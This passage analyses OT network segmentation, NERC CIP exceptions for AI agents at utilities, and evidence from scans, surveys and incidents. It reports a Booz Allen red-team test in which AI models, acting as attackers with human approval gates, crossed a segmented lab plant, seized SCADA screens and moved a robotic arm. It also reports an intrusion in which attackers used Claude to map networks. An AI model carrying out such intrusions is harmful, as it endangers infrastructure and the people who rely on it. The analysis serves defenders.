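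The transmission company might want its storm-repair agent to log in through the Intermediate System without a second factor because the agent can't read a code from a token. This claim should fail because the Intermediate System must require the second factor and is capable of doing so. The agent's inability to read the code is a limitation of the user. The standard also lists digital certificates, which software can present, as an example of an acceptable factor.

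A supplier's agent in a sealed controller is a harder case. R2 requires the company to be able to find and disable suppliers' remote sessions, but the controller might have no setting that turns off the supplier's link. The company could then use the phrase to claim an exception for the controller, but it would still have to provide an equally effective substitute. The obvious substitute is a firewall that can cut the link, and a company with such a firewall can meet the requirement without an exception.

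The phrase could matter more for the equipment around an agent. If an agent's virtual machine runs on old shared hardware that cannot restrict access to its configuration interface, the company might claim an exception for the hardware. The agent, or an intruder controlling it, might then be able to reach the settings that separate the virtual machine from others on that hardware. A good substitute for the missing restriction would be a physically separate network for the interface, which the standard lists as acceptable evidence for this part.

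An agent that relies on a model in a supplier's data centre may eventually come under different rules. According to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series*, NERC is developing an alternative set of standards for cloud services and leaving the existing ones unchanged. If the new standards allow cloud-hosted control software, a company could connect such an agent by complying with them, without having to argue for an exception.

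### Traffic that the company calls "needed"

Part 1.2 of CIP-005-8 may allow more than the exception does. It permits only "needed" traffic with a recorded reason, but the company decides what it needs. A company could record that "the agent reads breaker alarms to propose a restoration order after storms" and permit the connection. It can't use old equipment to excuse an open firewall, because the phrase about system capability doesn't apply to this part.

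The rules don't count that connection as an exception, so the company doesn't have to provide substitute protection for it or report it to NERC under the new program, and FERC's annual totals won't include it. An auditor can ask to see the reason, but part 1.2 doesn't specify how strong it must be. The rest of the revised standards' wording is also flexible. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval* explains that the standards are written around security objectives partly to support the adoption of new technology.

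A strict auditor could still object that the connection isn't "needed", even if the agent can't work without the alarms, because the company's operators restored power after storms for years without an agent. This argument is reasonable in the first year but weakens if the operators lose practice. The company might then be unable to restore power quickly without the agent, in which case the connection would meet even a strict reading of "needed".

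| Route | Who decides | Substitute protection | Who learns of it outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance, IEC 62443 | The owner's managers | None required | Nobody, under the procedure itself |
| Compensating countermeasure, IEC 62443 | The owner | Yes | Nobody, under the procedure itself |
| Technical feasibility exception, CIP | The company applies and the regulator's side approves | Comparable level of security | NERC and its regional bodies, before use |
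| "Per system capability", revised CIP | The company | Equally effective measure | NERC or a regional body, through a report |
| "Needed" traffic, CIP-005-8 part 1.2 | The company | None required | An auditor who asks |

### How a trial connection could become permanent

Exceptions could build up around agents through a series of small decisions, each reasonable at the time. For example, a utility might open a firewall rule for a trial and leave it in place because the trial went well. Later, an upgrade to its control software adds an AI feature that needs an internet connection, so the engineers open one. Operators come to rely on the agent's schedules and stop writing their own. By the time someone questions the connections, the operators on shift cannot easily work without them.

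The evidence for these steps is uneven. pv magazine USA's *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (2026) describes supplier connections at solar, wind and battery sites that are built into the equipment, run through permanent VPN tunnels, or depend on firewall rules that nobody has revisited since the site opened. Reviews repeatedly found operators who knew that suppliers had access but couldn't map every path, and some couldn't say whether a supplier was connected at a given moment. The article gives no counts and doesn't discuss AI agents.

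| Step | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A trial connection stays open | pv magazine USA describes old supplier connections that owners never reviewed | Documented for suppliers, inferred for agents |
| An upgrade brings AI that needs the internet | CISA reports that some OT devices have built-in AI that may need a connection | Documented |
| The owner opens the boundary to keep the feature | None | Inferred |
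| Staff rely on the agent and lose manual skills | CISA warns that both can happen | Expert warning, without measurements |
| The owner keeps the connection because closing it has become expensive | None | Inferred |

CISA also warns that suppliers may not disclose which functions make outside connections, so the owner may not know that the upgrade requires a decision. The default-deny firewall that Reynolds relies on would block an undisclosed connection at first. But if the AI feature stopped working, an engineer under pressure to fix it might add a rule allowing the connection without asking what the connection was for. This last step is also inferred.

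An AI agent can change while its exception stays the same. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier's model update can alter an AI tool's behaviour without changing the baseline, the record of installed software and settings that CIP-010 requires. The utility's change process may therefore miss the update. Managers' acceptance of the risk for one version of the model would then carry over to the next without anyone deciding that it should.

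An example with invented figures shows why reliance matters. The utility's engineers estimate a 1% chance each year that someone will misuse the agent's connection, at a cost of $300,000, so the expected loss is $3,000 a year. The agent saves $2,000 a year in electricity. The utility should close the connection at the end of the trial, because keeping it costs $1,000 a year more than it saves.

Three years later, the operators who could write a good schedule by hand have retired, and training their successors would cost $15,000. The annual figures haven't changed, but closing the connection would now take 15 years to pay for itself. Managers who would have rejected the connection at the start could sensibly decide to keep it. If they compared only future costs and benefits at each annual review, they would approve it every time.

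### The case that records and reviews keep exceptions few

The history of CIP exceptions gives some reason to doubt this forecast. Companies have been able to apply for technical feasibility exceptions for more than 15 years. NERC told FERC that the number of companies in the program was stable from one year to the next, and that new submissions had fallen significantly. Newer technology can also remove the need for an exception. MISO told FERC that companies using virtual machines can build systems that need fewer exceptions. It also suggested a shared list of common exceptions, so that NERC could retire them as equipment improved.

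The record is less reassuring for agents because those exceptions covered equipment that couldn't comply, in six listed circumstances, and someone outside the company had to approve each one. An owner who wants an agent is seeking a benefit, and "needed" traffic requires no outside approval. Exceptions also seem to end slowly. Every application had to include a plan for eventually eliminating the exception, yet the number of companies relying on them has not fallen. That may be reasonable for equipment that lasts more than twenty years, but a firewall rule for an agent has no natural end date.

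Rules on suppliers' access are becoming stricter. Since 1 April 2026, CIP-003-9 has required companies to identify active supplier connections to low-impact systems and to be able to disable them. According to pv magazine USA, many companies already restricted such access but couldn't prove it, so they may find forgotten connections as they gather the evidence now required. The requirement applies only to two-way access, so it wouldn't cover a one-way feed to a supplier's AI service. It also doesn't cover agents that the company runs itself.

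Owners can prevent some exceptions before they buy equipment, while they can still choose another product. CISA advises them to ask whether a product can run on site without continuous access to the internet or the supplier's cloud, and where its AI models are hosted. It also recommends that suppliers disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

Expiry dates would help most with forgotten connections. If the utility's firewall rule for the agent lapses every 90 days unless someone renews it, the connection for an abandoned trial closes without anyone having to remember it. People will always renew a connection they rely on, so the utility could require more than a signature. Operators might have to write the pumping schedule without the agent for one week in each 90-day period, as suggested earlier to keep them in practice. If they could no longer do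 it, the utility would find out within three months, while the people who knew how were probably still there to teach them. It could then avoid most of the $15,000 in retraining and still realistically close the connection.

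## How well segmentation has held in practice

The evidence on how well segmentation has held consists of network scans, surveys, and the few inspections and incidents that became public. Companies that sell segmentation or monitoring products paid for most of the scans and surveys, and few of these measure whether a boundary blocks traffic. Nobody publishes a count of the trial connections and supplier links that owners have forgotten to close.

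### What scans and inspections found

Researchers at the security company Forescout analysed 2.5 million devices on 47,700 network segments at 209 organisations. Only 13% of the segments with OT devices contained no other kinds of device, according to SC Media's *Just 13% of network segments are OT-only, says Forescout Research*. John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo took this to mean that only 13% of OT segments are "genuinely isolated".

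Forescout counted the kinds of device on each segment, which does not measure isolation. A segment that holds only PLCs would be among the 13% even if its firewall let in traffic from the whole internet, and a mixed segment may be well protected from outside. If Forescout classes ordinary Windows computers as IT, the water utility's pumping zone (P) would count as mixed once an operator's screen ran on one, although the screen belongs there.

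The figure still matters for containment, because devices on one segment can usually reach each other without passing a firewall. Mixing is also more common around OT than elsewhere. Of all the segments, 62% held a single category of device, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (2026). Forescout recommends keeping a continuous inventory of devices and controlling the traffic between segments, and it sells tools for both.

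Claroty, another vendor, looked for consumer gadgets among more than 45 million devices at over 30,000 hospitals, factories and other sites. Help Net Security's *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (2026) reports 963 game consoles at industrial sites, 89.5% of them on production networks. Those roughly 860 consoles suggest that some owners would not notice an unapproved device next to their control equipment, but they are too few to imply that most plants have one.

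Rodda and Mavroudis, who work for an Australian defence research body and the Alan Turing Institute, had no product to sell. They used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 68,243 OT devices that responded over the internet. The true number could be higher or lower, since Shodan misses some devices and some it finds are decoys set up by researchers to attract attackers. The count covers only the outermost boundary, so it would not include a PLC that can be reached from an office computer but not from the internet.

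In July 2025, CISA and the US Coast Guard (2025) described a search for intruders on the network of a critical infrastructure organisation, carried out at its invitation. They found none, but an ordinary user account on an office computer could connect to a machine on the SCADA network. Several jump hosts lacked the extra protection and monitoring that their role requires. Many workstations shared administrator passwords, which staff had stored in plain text in scripts.

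The team found no intruder, but this is weak evidence that there had never been one, because the organisation kept too few logs for the team to complete its planned checks. One organisation that volunteered also cannot represent the rest, although the agencies say several of the problems match what the Coast Guard saw elsewhere in 2024. Still, the team tested a real boundary by trying to cross it, which neither Forescout nor Claroty did.

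### Why projects stall

Cisco, which sells network equipment and segmentation software, has twice hired the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey security staff. For the *Segmentation Report*, published in October 2025, the firm questioned 1,000 people in the Americas, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia Pacific. Segmentation was a top priority for 79%, but only 33% had fully implemented it both between large areas of the network and around individual systems. A plant with sound zones and a DMZ but no finer boundaries inside them would not count as fully segmented by that measure.

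Cisco's *The Segmentation Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 400 practitioners at US companies, each of whom described one segmentation project that had failed in the previous two years. They rated twelve possible causes, and 84% of the projects had run into most or all of them. About one in twelve failed mainly because the rules took too much work to maintain and staff feared causing outages. That fear is probably stronger in a plant, where a wrongly blocked connection can stop production. More than 70% of the remedies respondents proposed concerned general project management, such as a longer timetable, even where they had blamed a technical problem.

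Since Vanson Bourne asked only about failures in 2026, the results can't show how often projects fail. Neither Cisco survey was limited to OT.

| Measurement | Sample | Who paid for it or carried it out | What it does not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forescout's scan | 47,700 segments at 209 organisations | Forescout, a vendor | Which traffic can enter or leave a segment |
| Claroty's scan | 45 million devices at 30,000 sites | Claroty, a vendor | Whether a console could command a controller |
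| Rodda and Mavroudis | 68,243 devices that answered from the internet | Public research bodies | Boundaries inside a company |
| CISA and the US Coast Guard | One organisation | US government | How common the problems are |
| Cisco, 2025 | 1,000 security staff | Cisco, a vendor | OT separately from IT |
| Cisco, 2026 | 400 failed projects | Cisco, a vendor | How many projects succeed |

### What CIP penalties reveal

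Penalty records should be better evidence, because auditors hold every covered power company to the same CIP rules. In January 2019, NERC filed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations, the largest CIP penalty it had made public. The violations included breaches of the perimeter rules in CIP-005, and NERC rated 13 of the 127 as serious risks. NERC withheld the company's name, but news reports identified it as Duke Energy. The settlement set one penalty for all the violations, so the penalty for the perimeter failures alone is unknown.

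Later cases are even harder to study. In September 2020, FERC and NERC staff decided to keep the details of CIP violations confidential because attackers could use them, so outsiders can't count CIP-005 penalties or tell whether perimeters have improved.

*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS Institute survey of 330 professionals, provides a rough substitute for data on segmentation itself. It found that 58% of respondents had at least one facility under mandatory security rules, and 26% of those reported a possible violation from an audit or their own review. The 26% figure covers every kind of security rule in several countries. Violations are also a poor measure of danger, because a company breaks CIP-005 if it permits a harmless connection without recording the reason, but may comply if it records a plausible reason for a risky one.

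### Connections that carried an intrusion across

In January 2003, the Slammer worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The firewall at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio blocked the worm's traffic, but a contractor's data line bypassed it and connected directly to the company's business network. Slammer entered through that line and spread from the business network to the connected plant network. The worm's traffic knocked out the display that summarises the reactor's safety data for nearly five hours and the plant's process computer for about six. The reactor had already been shut down for repairs for almost a year, and analogue backups kept working. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but the plant's staff hadn't installed it.

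In the 2017 Triton attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, intruders reached the engineering workstation for the safety instrumented system, which is supposed to work when everything else fails. The workstation was connected to the rest of the plant's network. The safety controllers had a physical key switch that should be in the programming position only while engineers are changing the logic, but someone had left it there. This let the intruders load their own code. In August, a fault in that code made the controllers' redundant processors disagree, and the controllers shut the plant down as designed. The reason the key was left in that position is not public, though it would have saved engineers a walk to the cabinet before each change.

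On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power (CHP) plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, described the attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. In each case the attackers got in through FortiGate devices exposed to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026). CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that at the wind farms, the same device provided remote access for staff and acted as the firewall. An intruder who took it over therefore controlled both remote access and the firewall rules.

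The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. At the CHP plant, the network boundary had already failed, but security software on the computers blocked the attackers' data-wiping program, and the heat stayed on.

In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also hit a second CHP plant that December. After more than three months of work, its investigators traced the attack back from the damage to a wind farm and found that the route involved a private APN, a closed section of a mobile phone network that companies use to connect remote equipment. A private APN keeps out the public internet, so it is easy to trust everything on it, but it does not protect one member from another whose site has an exposed device.

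| Incident | Exception | Why it existed | What still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | Contractor's line behind the firewall | The contractor's work for the company | Analogue backups, and the reactor was already off |
| Triton, 2017 | Networked safety workstation, key left in the programming position | Probably convenience for engineers | The controllers' own fault check |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Remote access open to the internet | Remote staff had to reach the sites | Local generation |
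| Second Polish CHP plant, 2025 | Private mobile network | Probably remote equipment without a cable connection | Not public |

In the cases where the outcome is known, the protection that held did not depend on the network. This is a reason to keep the utility's pressure loop inside the PLC, and the return to 5.0 bar inside P, however good the firewall around the agent is. However, incidents usually become public when they go badly, so intrusions that a firewall blocked are rarely reported.

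### Booz Allen's test on a segmented plant

In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published a test in which AI models acted as attackers. Its isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitated a factory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real PLCs, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The network had corporate, intermediate and production zones. The firm tested two leading models but declined to name them, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Its staff gave the models the subnet boundaries and general instructions, but no engineering documents. The models needed a person's approval before exploiting a weakness or causing any physical movement.

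The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model began acting in the control zone little more than 16 minutes after getting through the perimeter, as Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports. In another run, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control and moved it within minutes. In the SCADA test, the model first changed an unused copy of the operators' display. After detecting that the control-room screens hadn't changed, it found the live version and took over the screens.

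The same model found that one SCADA gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 OT devices across both of the plant's production areas, including every PLC the model had identified. Whoever controlled the gateway could reach all 14 without crossing another boundary. A person had set up those connections for the gateway's ordinary work. Whoever controlled an AI agent with access to several zones would have similar reach, so the utility should protect the agent's server as carefully as such a gateway.

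Firewalls, segmentation and security software on individual machines slowed the models, blocked some of their actions or flagged unusual activity. One controller rejected a stop command at first, and in one run a setting that allowed only local control prevented a motor from starting remotely. The models often found another method or route. There is no published time for the same attack on an unsegmented copy of the network, so the results can't show how many of the 16 minutes were due to the zones.

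Even so, 16 minutes is short compared with the time companies take to notice intruders. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that respondents to the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of 696 practitioners caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, which is about 90 times as long as the models needed.

Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* notes that Booz Allen chose both the environment and the objectives, and that other researchers would have to repeat the work to show how widely the results apply. Booz Allen also sells cyber defence services. The test shows that the models could cross this network with people approving the dangerous steps. A plant might resist them better if it had different equipment and an alert security team, or less well if it had a forgotten supplier connection.

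Attackers already use AI models in real intrusions. In May, according to Help Net Security, Dragos reported an intrusion at several Mexican government organisations in which commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, mapped the networks and identified a water-sector management system as a way into operational technology. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

### AI that owners have already connected

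*AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Help Net Security, 4 December 2026) reports a SANS Institute survey in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents didn't know whether another 26% could do so.

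If each organisation had one deployment and none were pilots, about 10% of all the organisations would knowingly have AI with write access (26% of 37%). Roughly another 10% might have it without knowing. The true shares are probably lower because some of the 37% were running only pilots. Not all of these systems are agents in the sense of the utility's examples, since a narrow controller like the one at Yokkaichi would also count.

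Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, says one reason for the uncertainty is that the AI platform, the cloud host and the control equipment often come from separate companies, none of which documents whether the combination can send a command. He recommends checks between the AI and the controller, much like those in the utility's checking program, and human approval for safety-related changes. The survey has a commercial connection, as SANS Institute (2026) scheduled its presentation jointly with a product marketing director from OPSWAT, which sells protection against infected files and removable media.

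Agents that help with security are rarer. Takepoint Research's *State of AI in OT Cybersecurity 2026* found that 16.2% of respondents were piloting an agent for OT security and 5.0% had one in production. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect a physical process. Two security vendors, Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, sponsored the survey, and both have an interest in showing wide enthusiasm for AI alongside weak protection. Nozomi announced the results in *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). An agent that investigates alerts may never change a setpoint, but it often needs to read from many zones at once, which makes it attractive to an intruder.

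There are no comparable figures for AI that staff use without approval. Food Engineering describes well-meaning employees who try public tools such as ChatGPT to improve control systems and maintenance. An engineer who pastes a PLC program into a chatbot opens no connection through the firewall, so neither a scan nor a review of firewall rules would reveal that the plant's control logic has left the plant. If the engineer then loads the chatbot's corrected version into the PLC, the chatbot has in effect written to level 1 through the engineer.

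### Where boundaries limited the damage

In May 2021, ransomware hit the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The intruders came in through a remote-access account that the company no longer used but had not closed. Investigators found no sign that they had reached the control network, so the boundary between IT and OT appears to have held. The company still shut the pipeline down for five days because it could not be sure at the time that the ransomware would not spread to the control network.

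Dragos's 2026 report compared intrusions across industrial sites. According to the SANS Institute, the same kinds of intrusion were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" at sites with sound network architecture. SANS attributes the difference to the structure of the networks rather than better tools or more staff. This is plausible, since an intruder who must break through several boundaries has more chances to set off an alarm. However, Dragos and SANS sell monitoring and training, and the comparison doesn't include the number of sites in each group.

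In Christopher's survey, regulated and unregulated sites had similar rates of incidents, but the regulated sites had about 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. In *Drive Regulations into Response*, Christopher takes this as evidence that regulation makes incidents less harmful.

The comparison between regulated and unregulated companies rests on few incidents. About 73 organisations, or 22% of the 330 respondents, had one. Roughly nine of the incidents (13%) led to financial loss or data compromise, and roughly six (8%) led to a risk to safety or reliability. Moving three or four cases from one group to the other could remove most of the difference. Regulated companies may also be larger and have more security staff. If the effect is real, segmentation could not explain all of it, because 72% of respondents with compliance programmes had invested in logging and detection as a result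 of those programmes. Christopher worked on an earlier version of the CIP standards at FERC and teaches a course on them.

The next survey shows little sign of general improvement. The share of organisations with an incident rose from 22% in 2025 to 34% in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). Some of the rise may be due to a different and larger group of respondents. Compromise of accounts shared between IT and OT, the weakness described earlier, was one of the two most common incident types, at 31%.

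The 2026 survey also raises doubts about isolation as a last resort. All the security leaders who answered expected their plants to keep running if an attacker took over their IT systems, and 38% expected to run indefinitely with OT cut off from everything else. Only 15% of practitioners said they could run critical processes safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. The group of leaders was small, as Help Net Security notes, and only 14% of them reported routine technical testing. The practitioners' question may also have been harder, because a plant cut off from IT can still have its SCADA system.
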